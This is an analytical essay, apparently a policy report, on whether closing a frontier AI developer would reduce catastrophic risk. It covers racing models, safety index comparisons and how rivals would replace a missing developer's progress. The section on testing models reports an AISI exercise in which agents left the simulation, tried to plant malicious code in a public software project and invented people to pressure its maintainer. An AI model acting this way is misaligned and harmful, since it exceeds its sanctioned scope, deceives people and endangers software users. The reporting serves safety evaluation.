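When one company slows, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize, which changes the rival's gain from speed in two opposing ways. Three evenly matched companies each win a third of the time. If one drops out of contention, the other two each win half the time, and an extra month's lead shifts the odds more than it would among three. But each rival also already expects a larger payoff, so the same improvement in its odds is worth proportionally less, and it would lose more in a catastrophe.

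For a small slowdown by one of several level companies, Gan shows that rivals slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the ratio of the prize to B is below that. With two companies, the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows. With three it is 3, with four it is 8 and with five it is 15. The more companies there are, the larger the prize must be before restraint by one of them spreads.

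Gan uses a ratio of 3, which is exactly on the boundary for three companies. In his baseline, a small slowdown therefore produces no response, and the rivals move to 35 percent only because the company almost stops. The direction of the response is sensitive to the ratio, which nobody has measured.

The response is limited, though. If one of three companies leaves the contest and the others count the same share of the hazard as before, then under the formula a rival's gain from better odds rises by at most 12.5 percent, when the prize is tiny compared with B, and falls by at most 25 percent, when the prize is enormous. At Gan's ratio, it falls by 10 percent.

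### One company closes

With two companies instead of three, Gan's model gives a risk of 53 percent. The two remaining companies put 11 percent of their computing power into research and take 27.7 months. Whether this is strong evidence against the replaceability claim depends on what happens to the share of the hazard that came from the company that closed.

Gan holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any given speed, so the two remaining developers each account for half of it instead of a third, and each takes more of the danger it creates into account. Their hurdle falls from 8.3 to 5 percent a month. If they had kept racing at the old speed, the risk would have stayed at 75 percent, so the whole 22-point fall is a race effect.

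He also considers a case in which each remaining company's hazard stays the same when one closes, so the closed company's third of the total disappears. Each remaining company still contributes only a third of the original total, and its hurdle falls only to 7.5 percent. The second row of this illustrative table applies his formulas to that case.

| What stays fixed when one of three closes | Survivors' research share | Length of takeoff | Risk if survivors don't react | Risk after they react |
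|---|---|---|---|---|
| The industry's hazard at a given speed | 11% | 27.7 months | 75% | 53% |
| Each company's hazard at a given speed | About 34% | About 20 months | 60% | About 55.5% |

The final risks are only a few points apart, but they have different causes. The first row fits a developer that believes the danger would move to a rival along with its users, in which case closing helps only if the remaining developers slow down. The second row fits better if the danger comes from each separate attempt to build powerful AI, because closing then helps even if the other developers don't change their behavior. Gan chose the first assumption to isolate the companies' incentives and doesn't claim that it describes real hazards.

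The number of companies matters even more. In Gan's baseline, companies race at the maximum possible research share, 95 percent, whether there are four or five of them, and the risk is 81 percent in both cases. If one of five closed and the industry's hazard stayed fixed, neither figure would change, and the replaceability claim would hold exactly. This case is relevant in practice because an estimated five to eight companies fall under California's law.

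These calculations give the two surviving companies none of the closed company's computing power, unlike the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In Gan's model, giving the survivors those chips wouldn't change the 53 percent, because computing power doesn't limit how much research they choose to do. They would do the same amount and use the extra chips to serve customers.

### Safer methods and faster racing

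A developer that shares better safety methods could reduce the danger from its rivals' systems, but in Gan's model the rivals respond by speeding up, which removes some of the benefit. If every company's safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if they kept their original speed. Because the companies raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements he tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. Fudenberg and Koh found that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, but the firms in their model can observe and react to each other, while those in Gan's choose only once.

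More spending on safety has a similar effect. If a rule made every company put 25 percent of its computing power into safety and let it choose how to use the rest, the companies would put all the rest into research. The risk would be 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but did not agree to limit their speed.

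### How much the results depend on the inputs

Gan assumes the shares of computing power instead of measuring them, but *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares them with reported spending. About three quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing power went to research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73 percent of its spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, although this includes free users and internal use. So the assumed research share of 50 percent may be too low, but correcting it changes little. If Gan raises the share to 75 percent for racing companies and refits the contest, the risk is 79 percent, and the contest still explains 92 percent of the gap when it is removed first.

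The prize has a much larger effect, as these illustrative results for three racing companies show.

| Change from the baseline | Research share | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| An early arrival helps half as much | 8% | 49% |
| An early arrival helps twice as much | 95% | 81% |
| Prize is a quarter of the industry's stake, not half | 8% | 49% |
| Prize is three quarters of the industry's stake | 95% | 81% |

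For some plausible inputs, no value of κ makes three companies settle at 50 percent research. This happens if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, and the forecasts Gan cites have medians between 9 and 18 months. It also happens if a 12-month pause would leave the risk above about 49 percent, where Gan assumes 40 percent, or if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, a range that includes the median answers in surveys of AI researchers. At such low risks, discounting and uncounted hazard alone push the companies past 50 percent, so the contest explains none of the assumed speed.

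Gan's model holds research shares constant, which is a serious restriction. A company that slows down can never speed up again, and its rivals know this, so Gan tests an unbreakable commitment that no real company has made. The model also doesn't let rivals wait and see what happens, match a pause or exploit one halfway through. Safety effort is fixed too, and rivals that speed up take computing power from their customers. The model therefore leaves out the form of racing that people fear most, in which rivals skip precautions.

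The model also assumes that the danger ends when each company completes its takeoff. In the companion paper on computing power, Gan instead lets a quarter of the final monthly state hazard continue after that point, declining as safety knowledge grows. This raises the full-speed risk from 75 to 95.6 percent.

The model also leaves out foreign competitors, which affects how to read the 27 percent. The full common rule needs 69 months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a foreign follower that is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. The follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. If a common rule can delay arrival by no more than those 12 months, the lowest risk it can reach is 47 percent, a reduction of 28 points. One company that almost stops achieves 18 of those points,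 bringing the risk down to 57 percent, but it gives up nearly all hope of the prize.

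## Comparing safety practice to find the replacement level

Gan's three hypothetical companies all put the same effort into safety, so none has a safety margin over the others. Real developers differ, and several organisations grade them on safety. Anthropic comes first in two detailed sets of grades, but its lead over OpenAI is small, and its model behaved worse than OpenAI's in a British government test in July 2026. Nobody has shown that developers with better grades are less likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer's safety margin also depends on which developer would take its place if it were gone.

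### Who would take the place

A mix of rivals, weighted by capability, is a more realistic replacement for the developer than the single rival with the next most capable model. Customers who want the best model would go to that rival, but other customers and staff would go to different places. Some staff might found a new company, and some customers might switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify.

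The choice of replacement can turn a positive margin into a negative one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table uses these scores as a measure of carefulness to compare OpenAI, at 2.28, with different replacements. The weights in the two mixed rows are invented.

| OpenAI's replacement | Score | OpenAI's margin |
|---|---|---|
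| Anthropic | 2.66 | −0.38 |
| 70% Anthropic, 30% Google DeepMind | 2.47 | −0.19 |
| 50% Anthropic, 30% Google DeepMind, 10% Meta, 10% xAI | 2.13 | +0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | +0.27 |
| DeepSeek (open-weight) | 0.47 | +1.81 |

If only Anthropic and Google DeepMind replaced OpenAI, OpenAI would count as the safer choice as long as Anthropic took less than about 42 percent of OpenAI's place. Anthropic has the highest score in the index, so its margin is positive against every other company, ranging from 0.38 against OpenAI to 2.33 against the French company Mistral.

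A new company has no safety record to assess. Its founders might keep their old employer's precautions, or they might have left because they thought those precautions slowed the work too much.

Comparing a developer with an open-weight replacement requires a correction for capability. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the Future of Life Institute chose which companies to assess in April 2026. If DeepSeek took OpenAI's place, dangerous capabilities would probably arrive later, and that delay should be counted as part of the acceleration effect. The safety margin should be measured by comparing the two companies at the same level of capability, because otherwise a company with weak models will look more careful than it is.

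At equal capability, an open-weight model is harder to control, because users can retrain it to remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. Mistral, which came last in the index, told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That may be fair for some indicators, such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot, but removable safeguards do make a model more hazardous.

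The baseline also changes over time. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A company that named xAI as its likely replacement could have claimed a larger safety margin in July without improving its own practices.

### Grading documents and disclosures

For the July index, seven outside experts judged the companies on 37 indicators in six domains. They used evidence up to June 3, including company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The experts graded the domains they knew best and weighted the indicators as they saw fit. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

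Most of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from governance (B against C), information sharing (B+ against B−) and current harms (B− against C). The two companies are nearly level in the other three domains, which are more directly related to catastrophic risk. Both get C+ for risk assessment, though OpenAI is slightly ahead, and both get D+ for existential safety. For safety frameworks, Anthropic gets B− and OpenAI gets C+.

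SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, grades only the frameworks. Its study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve companies' published policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The table shows SaferAI's scores beside the Future of Life Institute's. A dash means SaferAI didn't score the company.

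| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | SaferAI, frameworks only |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | – |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – |

On paper, Anthropic and OpenAI score one percentage point apart. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and reasonable evaluators might disagree, so a one-point gap means little. OpenAI scores higher for identifying and analysing risks, while Anthropic scores higher for governance and, by three points, for treating risks, which covers the safeguards.

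The two ratings disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments than Google DeepMind's, which leaves more to the company's discretion. Broader ratings also count things like safety research, where Google DeepMind does better than Meta.

SaferAI's 34 percent score also applies to a policy that Anthropic has since replaced, version 2.2 from May 2025. The study closed before February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. Under SaferAI's method, the weaker promise would probably lower Anthropic's score, while its new risk reports and outside reviews would probably raise it.

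The Future of Life Institute graded Anthropic's new policy in July. The company's grade for safety frameworks rose to B−, from C+ in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), even though one reviewer complained that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Its overall score barely changed, from 2.67 to 2.66. A company can therefore drop an important commitment without losing its place in the ranking. The reviewers may have thought that better reporting made up for the lost commitment, or one indicator out of 37 may have too little weight to change the overall score much.

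Companies don't always follow their safety frameworks, either. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. They also check only whether a framework describes a process, so a company can score well even if it sets a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

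### Testing the models themselves

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests models from several developers on the same tasks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which AI agents were given a simulated computer network to break into. The agents had access to the live internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models.

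In ten runs, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious attempt, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Number of actions |
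|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These rates are weak evidence that Anthropic's safety margin would be negative with OpenAI as the replacement. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents used. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. If Mythos 5 got more of those runs, the comparison is biased against it. AISI also can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

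Switching off the classifiers lets AISI see what a model will do, but it also removes part of each company's safeguards. If one company's filters are much better than the other's, the ranking could reverse for the products people use. The five models with clean records may have been more restrained, or less able to carry out a long deception.

AISI and another testing organisation reported on the same day in August that Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to compromise outside systems, sometimes successfully, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The problem therefore isn't confined to one company, although Anthropic's model was caught far more often in the July test.

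### Incidents and the penalty for disclosure

The year's other incidents seem useful for checking the rankings. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers cite lawsuits that allege OpenAI's chatbot contributed to a suicide, and others that connect Google with deaths and self-harm through the chatbot company Character.ai. They also cite a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. They criticise Anthropic for its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

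But the reviewers had already considered these cases when they gave Anthropic a B− for current harms, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D−, so the cases don't independently confirm the grades. Most of the cases are also weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because a company could protect children badly and guard against biological weapons well, or the reverse.

The July test is a better check because it came after the index stopped collecting evidence and because agents that deceive people to complete a task are closer to what people fear from advanced AI. Its results contradict the index's ranking of the top two companies. The cut-off also works against Anthropic, which gets no credit for pausing the general release of new advanced models on November 30 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

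Counting published incidents is biased against companies that find and publish a larger share of their incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company has 10 incidents in a year and finds and publishes 8 of them, while another has 30 and publishes only 3. The first company looks worse because it has more than twice as many published incidents, even though it had a third as many incidents overall.

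This is a practical problem for the 2026 comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported incidents of their own before AISI published its findings. AISI could switch off their filters because it is a trusted testing partner, and a developer that refused such access would have no comparable record. Detection can also depend on luck. AISI wasn't watching the runs live, and it noticed the July behavior only because its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where data comes from.

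Disclosure has the opposite effect on a safety index, where it tends to raise a company's marks. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. Information sharing is one of the six domains in its index, and a company that says nothing about its testing will tend to lose marks for testing too. xAI didn't answer the latest survey, the first it has missed since the index began, which may explain part of its fall.

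So a company that discloses more will tend to look safer than it is in an index and more dangerous than it is in a list of incidents. The best remedy is for an outsider to run the same test on every company's models and publish all the results. AISI's July runs come closest to this, though AISI designed them to measure hacking ability and found the misbehavior by accident.

### From a grade to a hazard

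To use a grade in a risk estimate, a developer has to convert it into a difference in hazard. No published index has been shown to predict hazard, and testing one would be hard because no AI catastrophe has occurred and there are only about a dozen companies to compare. Stelling and colleagues suggest that better frameworks could substantially improve safety, but they say openly that they are assuming this link.

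For a sense of scale, suppose, as an invented rule, that the hazard from a company's models is proportional to how far its score falls below the maximum of 4.3. Anthropic is 1.64 below the maximum and OpenAI 2.02, so Anthropic's models would carry 19 percent less hazard. If a replacement with OpenAI's score would account for a third of the industry's hazard, having Anthropic in its place would lower the industry's hazard by 6 percent. With the cumulative hazard of 0.40 from the earlier invented example, that would lower the probability of catastrophe from 33.0 to 31.3 percent.

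Even this modest gain of 1.7 percentage points requires Anthropic's advantage to apply to every source of the hazard. If four fifths of the hazard comes from problems that neither company has solved, the advantage applies only to the remaining fifth, and the gain shrinks to 0.3 percentage points.

The ratings suggest that the shared part is large. No company in the index gets more than a D+ for existential safety. None ran controlled trials of how much its flagship model would help people cause harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. In SaferAI's study, no company scored above 10 percent on its search for kinds of risk it hadn't already listed. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused companies of "safety-washing", presenting their products as safer than the alternatives when the products hardly differ on the largest risks.

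Protection against theft could change the margin more than anything the indices grade well. Thieves who copy a model can run it without its developer's filters and monitoring, which defeats much of the developer's safety work. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting their models because they rarely disclose it. SaferAI scores companies' security promises, but not whether the security works. Here too, the leading developers may differ little. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is currently impossible and will probably need government help.

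Some critics think this kind of comparison overlooks the main problem with Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announces that the organisation has joined a coalition, which objects that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it. That complaint is mainly about the acceleration and race effects, so it could be right even if Anthropic deserved first place in every safety index.

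### When rivals copy a practice

A company's measured safety margin shrinks whenever a rival adopts its precautions, even though the world gets safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies each contribute a third of a cumulative hazard of 0.40. One develops a safeguard that cuts the hazard from the models of any company that adopts it by 30 percent.

| Who uses the safeguard | Inventor's margin over rivals | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
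|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 0.40 | 33.0% |
| Only its inventor | 30% | 0.36 | 30.2% |
| All three companies | None | 0.28 | 24.4% |

The inventor does the most good in the last row, where comparing the three companies would show no difference between them. Copying changes how careful the whole frontier is, so it belongs to the safety margin effect, but grading companies against one another doesn't measure it. Because rivals copy the inventor, their current grades overstate how careful a replacement would have been if the inventor had never existed.

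Using SaferAI's figures, Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 51 percent if it adopted, on each criterion, the best provision that any of the twelve companies had published. Anthropic now scores 16 points above the median of 18 percent. If all twelve companies adopted the best provisions, they would all score 51 percent and Anthropic would have no lead.

A developer that invents a safeguard deserves credit only for what its rivals wouldn't have done anyway. If they would have developed the same safeguard a year later, it gets credit for that year. This applies the replaceability claim to safety work, and a developer that uses the claim to excuse its contribution to capabilities should apply it here too.

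### Did OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow Anthropic?

Anthropic claims this kind of influence, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The dates roughly fit, since Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

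The order of publication doesn't show that Anthropic caused the others to act, because governments were also asking for such policies. Google DeepMind published days before the AI summit in Seoul, where companies promised governments that they would write safety frameworks. Most of the twelve policies SaferAI scored came after that promise. Six other companies made the same promise but hadn't published anything by the time of the study, so neither Anthropic's example nor a public pledge was enough to get them to publish.

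The policies are more similar in structure than in strength. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds shared components, such as plans for when to test models and how to hold the company to account, but stresses that each policy takes its own approach and that some differ substantially. SaferAI scored Google DeepMind at 20 percent and Anthropic at 34 percent, which also suggests that Google DeepMind copied the outline more than the detail.

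If timing is enough to credit Anthropic for its rivals' safety policies, it is also enough to assign Anthropic some blame for their weakening. In October 2024, Anthropic made its safeguards partly conditional on rivals' behavior, and by April 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published similar clauses. The Future of Life Institute now finds that both companies and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause even if others don't. All four may have been responding to the same competition, but that may also be why they wrote the policies in the first place.

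Anthropic also says that some companies have introduced biological weapons filters similar to its own. These filters could be better evidence that the hazard has fallen than a similar document would be, because they change what an attacker can get from a model. Anthropic's announcement doesn't name the companies or show that they learned from Anthropic.

Some of this influence would outlast the company. Williams and Freund describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, and developers there would still have to follow those laws if Anthropic closed. The practices rivals have already copied are therefore a reason to think that founding Anthropic reduced risk, but a much weaker reason to think that keeping it open does. That depends on the precautions it has yet to invent and on whether rivals would drop the old ones if it closed.

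## How much of a missing developer's progress others would supply

A developer's safety margin depends on who would replace it, and its acceleration effect depends on how much of its work the replacements would do. The replacement share, ρ, is the fraction of a missing developer's contribution to frontier progress that others would supply. The replaceability claim holds only if ρ is 1 or very close to it. Test scores show that rivals usually match a leading model within a few months, but they don't show how long rivals would have taken without a leader to learn from.

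### The share in an ordinary market

For an ordinary product, two elasticities determine the replacement share. The elasticity of supply, E_s, is the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand, E_d, is the percentage change in what customers buy, which is negative because they buy less. When a small producer closes, the price rises until extra output from the others and lower purchases together fill the gap. The share that the others supply is

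ρ = E_s ÷ (E_s + |E_d|)

Suppose a city's bakeries sell 1,000 loaves a day, E_s is 2 and E_d is −0.5. One bakery, which makes 10 of those loaves, closes. The price rises by 0.4 percent, the other bakeries bake 8 more loaves and customers buy 2 fewer, so ρ is 0.8. The other bakeries would replace all 10 loaves only if customers bought the same amount at any price, or if those bakeries could expand without their costs rising.

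The formula suits the sale of AI services, because customers of a company that shuts down can buy from another, but it suits frontier progress less well. It includes how much progress others would supply but leaves out how much later they would supply it.

Ideas also differ from loaves because many companies can use the same one. If two companies would have made a discovery in the same month, losing one of them would not delay the discovery, even if nobody hired the lost company's staff. But if only the lost company would have made it, giving its rivals more chips may not make up for the loss.

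Any progress that rivals add by moving safety researchers to capabilities belongs to the race effect, so ρ leaves it out.

### How soon rivals match a record

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch counts even the smallest increase as a change of leader, and its scores shift slightly when it adds new data.

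Many of these new leaders replaced a model from the same company. In the scores Epoch AI used in September 2026, the lead passed between companies only nine times in that period, and OpenAI held it for about 80 percent of the time. The seven-week figure is therefore a better measure of how often companies release models than of how quickly one company can replace another.

If the leading company shuts down, the frontier falls back to the best model any other company has. The index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so losing a 2-point lead sets the frontier back about 1.7 months. This immediate setback is zero if the company that shuts down isn't in the lead.

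On September 1, 2026, Anthropic's best model led OpenAI's by 0.8 points in these data, or about three weeks of progress. If both companies had closed that day, the best remaining model would have been Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was about 5 points behind, or 4.4 months of progress. Losing both companies can therefore set the frontier back much further than losing either one, because each is the other's closest replacement.

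Epoch's data also show how much later each record would have come if one company's models hadn't existed and everyone else had released the same models on the same dates. The table covers the 17 records from February 2024 to June 2026.

| Company removed | Records it set | Time until another company reached the same score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 5 weeks to 7 months, median 3.4 months |
| Anthropic | 3 | 6 weeks, 12 weeks, and at least 12 weeks |
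| Google DeepMind | 2 | 2 and 3 weeks |

The third Anthropic record was still unmatched when Epoch collected the data. The seven-month wait is also sensitive to small differences in score. No other company beat OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, until November, but xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after 12 weeks, well within the margin of error.

Release dates also leave uncertain how far apart developers are, because a company may hold back a finished model for months. A rival that seems three months behind could already have an equal, unreleased model. It could also be further behind than it seems if the leader is holding back a better model.

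### What rivals learned from the leader

The wait before rivals catch up understates a leader's contribution if the rivals were copying it. In a made-up example, rivals need three months to copy a discovery but would have needed twelve to make it themselves. The measured wait is three months, although the leader brought the discovery forward by twelve. Easier copying would shorten the wait without reducing the leader's contribution.

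Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, are a good test case. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and the full o1 in December. A Google DeepMind model passed o1's score 3.4 months later. Epoch AI finds that the top score among models without such reasoning rose by about 6 points a year. If that trend had continued, those models would have reached o1's score around April 2026, 16 months after o1.

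OpenAI may have brought that level of capability forward by about 3 to 16 months. The low end assumes that rivals would have developed reasoning models just as fast without OpenAI's example. The high end assumes that by April 2026 nobody else would have developed them or found another way to speed up. Neither assumption is very plausible, but the gap between the two estimates shows how little we can infer from the scores about what would have happened without the leader.

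Some evidence favours the low end. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. It linked the change to reasoning models and to frontier companies' growing interest in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. If several companies were already working on this, OpenAI's absence would have delayed reasoning models less.

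The history of open-weight models suggests that seeing another developer succeed helps others catch up. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a comparison based on a set of machine learning tasks, open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek released the first strong open reasoning model only four months after o1-preview, though it didn't fully catch up. DeepSeek may already have been close to the method, but it also knew by then that the approach worked.

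This uncertainty matters most in judging whether a company should have been founded, because closing it today would affect only its future discoveries.

### Open-weight models as a floor

Even if every company that keeps its models private shut down, people could continue from the open-weight models they had already downloaded. Available capabilities could therefore fall back no further than the open-weight lag, which sets a minimum on how much of the missing progress others would supply.

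Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, Epoch looks for the most recent leading model that wasn't significantly better than the best open-weight one. This test is lenient because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of resampled datasets. If its central score has to be higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

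The true lag could be even longer. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise more for the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models.

The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyberattack and defence tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That figure is more relevant than the general average for a catastrophe that starts with a cyberattack.

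For everyday commercial work, other developers' models may be closer substitutes. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. Customers could switch to such models even if the models' most dangerous capabilities were half a year behind.

If every American developer stopped, the best remaining models would be behind by a similar amount. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

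These lags limit how much capability would be lost immediately, but not how much progress would slow afterwards. Open-weight developers learn from closed models and sometimes train on their answers. Without closed models, they would have to make more of the discoveries themselves, and their four-month lag is weak evidence of how fast they would do so.

### The lasting slowdown

After the immediate slip, progress continues with fewer resources. Let w be the missing developer's share of the research effort at the frontier. If others supply a fraction ρ of that effort, the part lost is w(1 − ρ). The new speed, as a fraction of the old one, is

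(1 − w(1 − ρ))^ε

where ε is the research elasticity, which measures how much speed depends on effort. With ε at 1, halving the effort halves the speed. Gan uses 0.5 for computing power in his takeoff model.

With illustrative values of 0.25 for w, 0.7 for ρ and 0.5 for ε, the field loses 7.5 percent of its research effort, and its speed falls to 0.962 (the square root of 0.925) of what it was. Progress is about 4 percent slower, so work that would have taken 24 months takes about 25.

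The next table varies these illustrative inputs and gives the extra months needed for 24 months of progress.

| Replacement share, ρ | w = 0.25, ε = 0.5 | w = 0.40, ε = 0.5 | w = 0.25, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the leader exited with a 2-point lead, the frontier would immediately slip back, which would add 1.7 months to the delay. With the illustrative values above, the total delay would be 2.7 months, somewhat more than the two months assumed for the invented company that closes today.

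A one-month delay matters if the danger is large. In the earlier invented example, the probability of catastrophe was 33.0 percent and each lost month raised the hazard by 6 percent, so bringing capabilities forward by one month adds 1.6 percentage points to that probability. A developer can therefore add noticeably to the risk even if it is right that rivals would do 70 percent of its work.

The formula overstates the slowdown if the remaining companies' resources are growing quickly. In Gan's model, halving the share of computing power used for research lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to only 22.1, because total computing power doubles every six months. At that growth rate, the field makes up a 7.5 percent loss of computing power in about three weeks. Applying his equations to the example above cuts the one-month delay to about half a month. But this estimate assumes the growth would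 continue without the missing developer, which is doubtful if the developer's successes help attract the money that funds it.

The size of w is also hard to determine. If five to eight companies were equally large, each would have between an eighth and a fifth of the effort, but the leaders are larger than the rest. A company's share of the chips understates its contribution if it makes unusually many of the discoveries others build on.

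### Where the chips and contracts would go

The replacement share (ρ) of 0.7 is an assumption. With invented numbers, for example, ρ would be about that high if 90 percent of the resources of a company that shut down reached other frontier developers, those developers put 85 percent as much of them into capability research as the company had, and the resources were 90 percent as productive there. Multiplying the three gives 0.69, so almost a third of the original effort would be lost, even though each step loses 15 percent or less.

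The market for chips helps with the first of these numbers. A developer is a buyer in this market, so its exit lowers the price. Other buyers then take more chips, and manufacturers make fewer. The fraction of the missing company's chips that other buyers take is

|E_d| ÷ (E_s + |E_d|)

For chips already in data centres, E_s is zero because lower prices can't undo their manufacture. The fraction is therefore 1, and the price falls until somebody uses them. Most of the electricity supply would also stay with the data centre and pass to the new user. For chips not yet made, if E_s is 2 and E_d is −1 (again, invented values), other buyers take only a third of what the missing company would have bought, and manufacturers never make the rest.

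On this reasoning, the replacement share for computing power could start high and fall over several years as manufacturers cut back production. A chip shortage would raise it, because rivals that can't buy as many chips as they want would quickly take the ones the missing developer would have bought.

Long contracts would slow the fall. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running years into the future. They point out that suppliers can't undo what they have already built. If Anthropic closed, its suppliers would have strong reason to finish half-built data centres and find new tenants, but less reason to start those still being planned, especially if Anthropic could no longer pay.

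If a frontier AI developer closed, its chips might not go to other frontier developers. Banks, drug companies or smaller AI firms could rent some of them. Rivals would also have to use part of the freed computing power to serve the closed company's customers, which would leave less for research.

The size of the replacement share matters more than how quickly others reach it. In the illustrative example, if the share rose evenly from zero to 0.7 over six months instead of reaching 0.7 immediately, only about one more week of progress would be lost.

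### How quickly staff become useful elsewhere

None of the three companies that have led Epoch's index since 2023 has shut down, and those that paused in 2026 kept their chips and staff. The best available evidence on staff comes from new teams.

Meta set up a new AI lab in the summer of 2025, partly by hiring from rivals. Its first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored just below the record that Google DeepMind had set less than five months earlier. So a company with plenty of chips and money can build a nearly frontier-level team from new hires in under a year. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff in early 2025, was slower. Its best model in July 2026 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 had eleven months before.

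Researchers who joined an existing frontier company would probably be productive sooner than either of these teams, because they wouldn't need to build everything from scratch. But some might leave the field, and a team that worked well together could lose part of its value if its members scattered across several companies.

Meta's earlier troubles offer a rough test of what happens when a developer drops out. In July 2024 its best model was only 1 point behind the leader on Epoch's index. By April 2025 its newest model was nearly 12 points behind, yet progress at the frontier had sped up. This is consistent with other developers supplying a large share of a missing developer's progress, but Meta had kept its own chips and most of its staff, and reasoning models arrived in the same months. Meta also hadn't set any record on the index since GPT-4's release, so its decline is a poor guide to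 what would happen if OpenAI closed.

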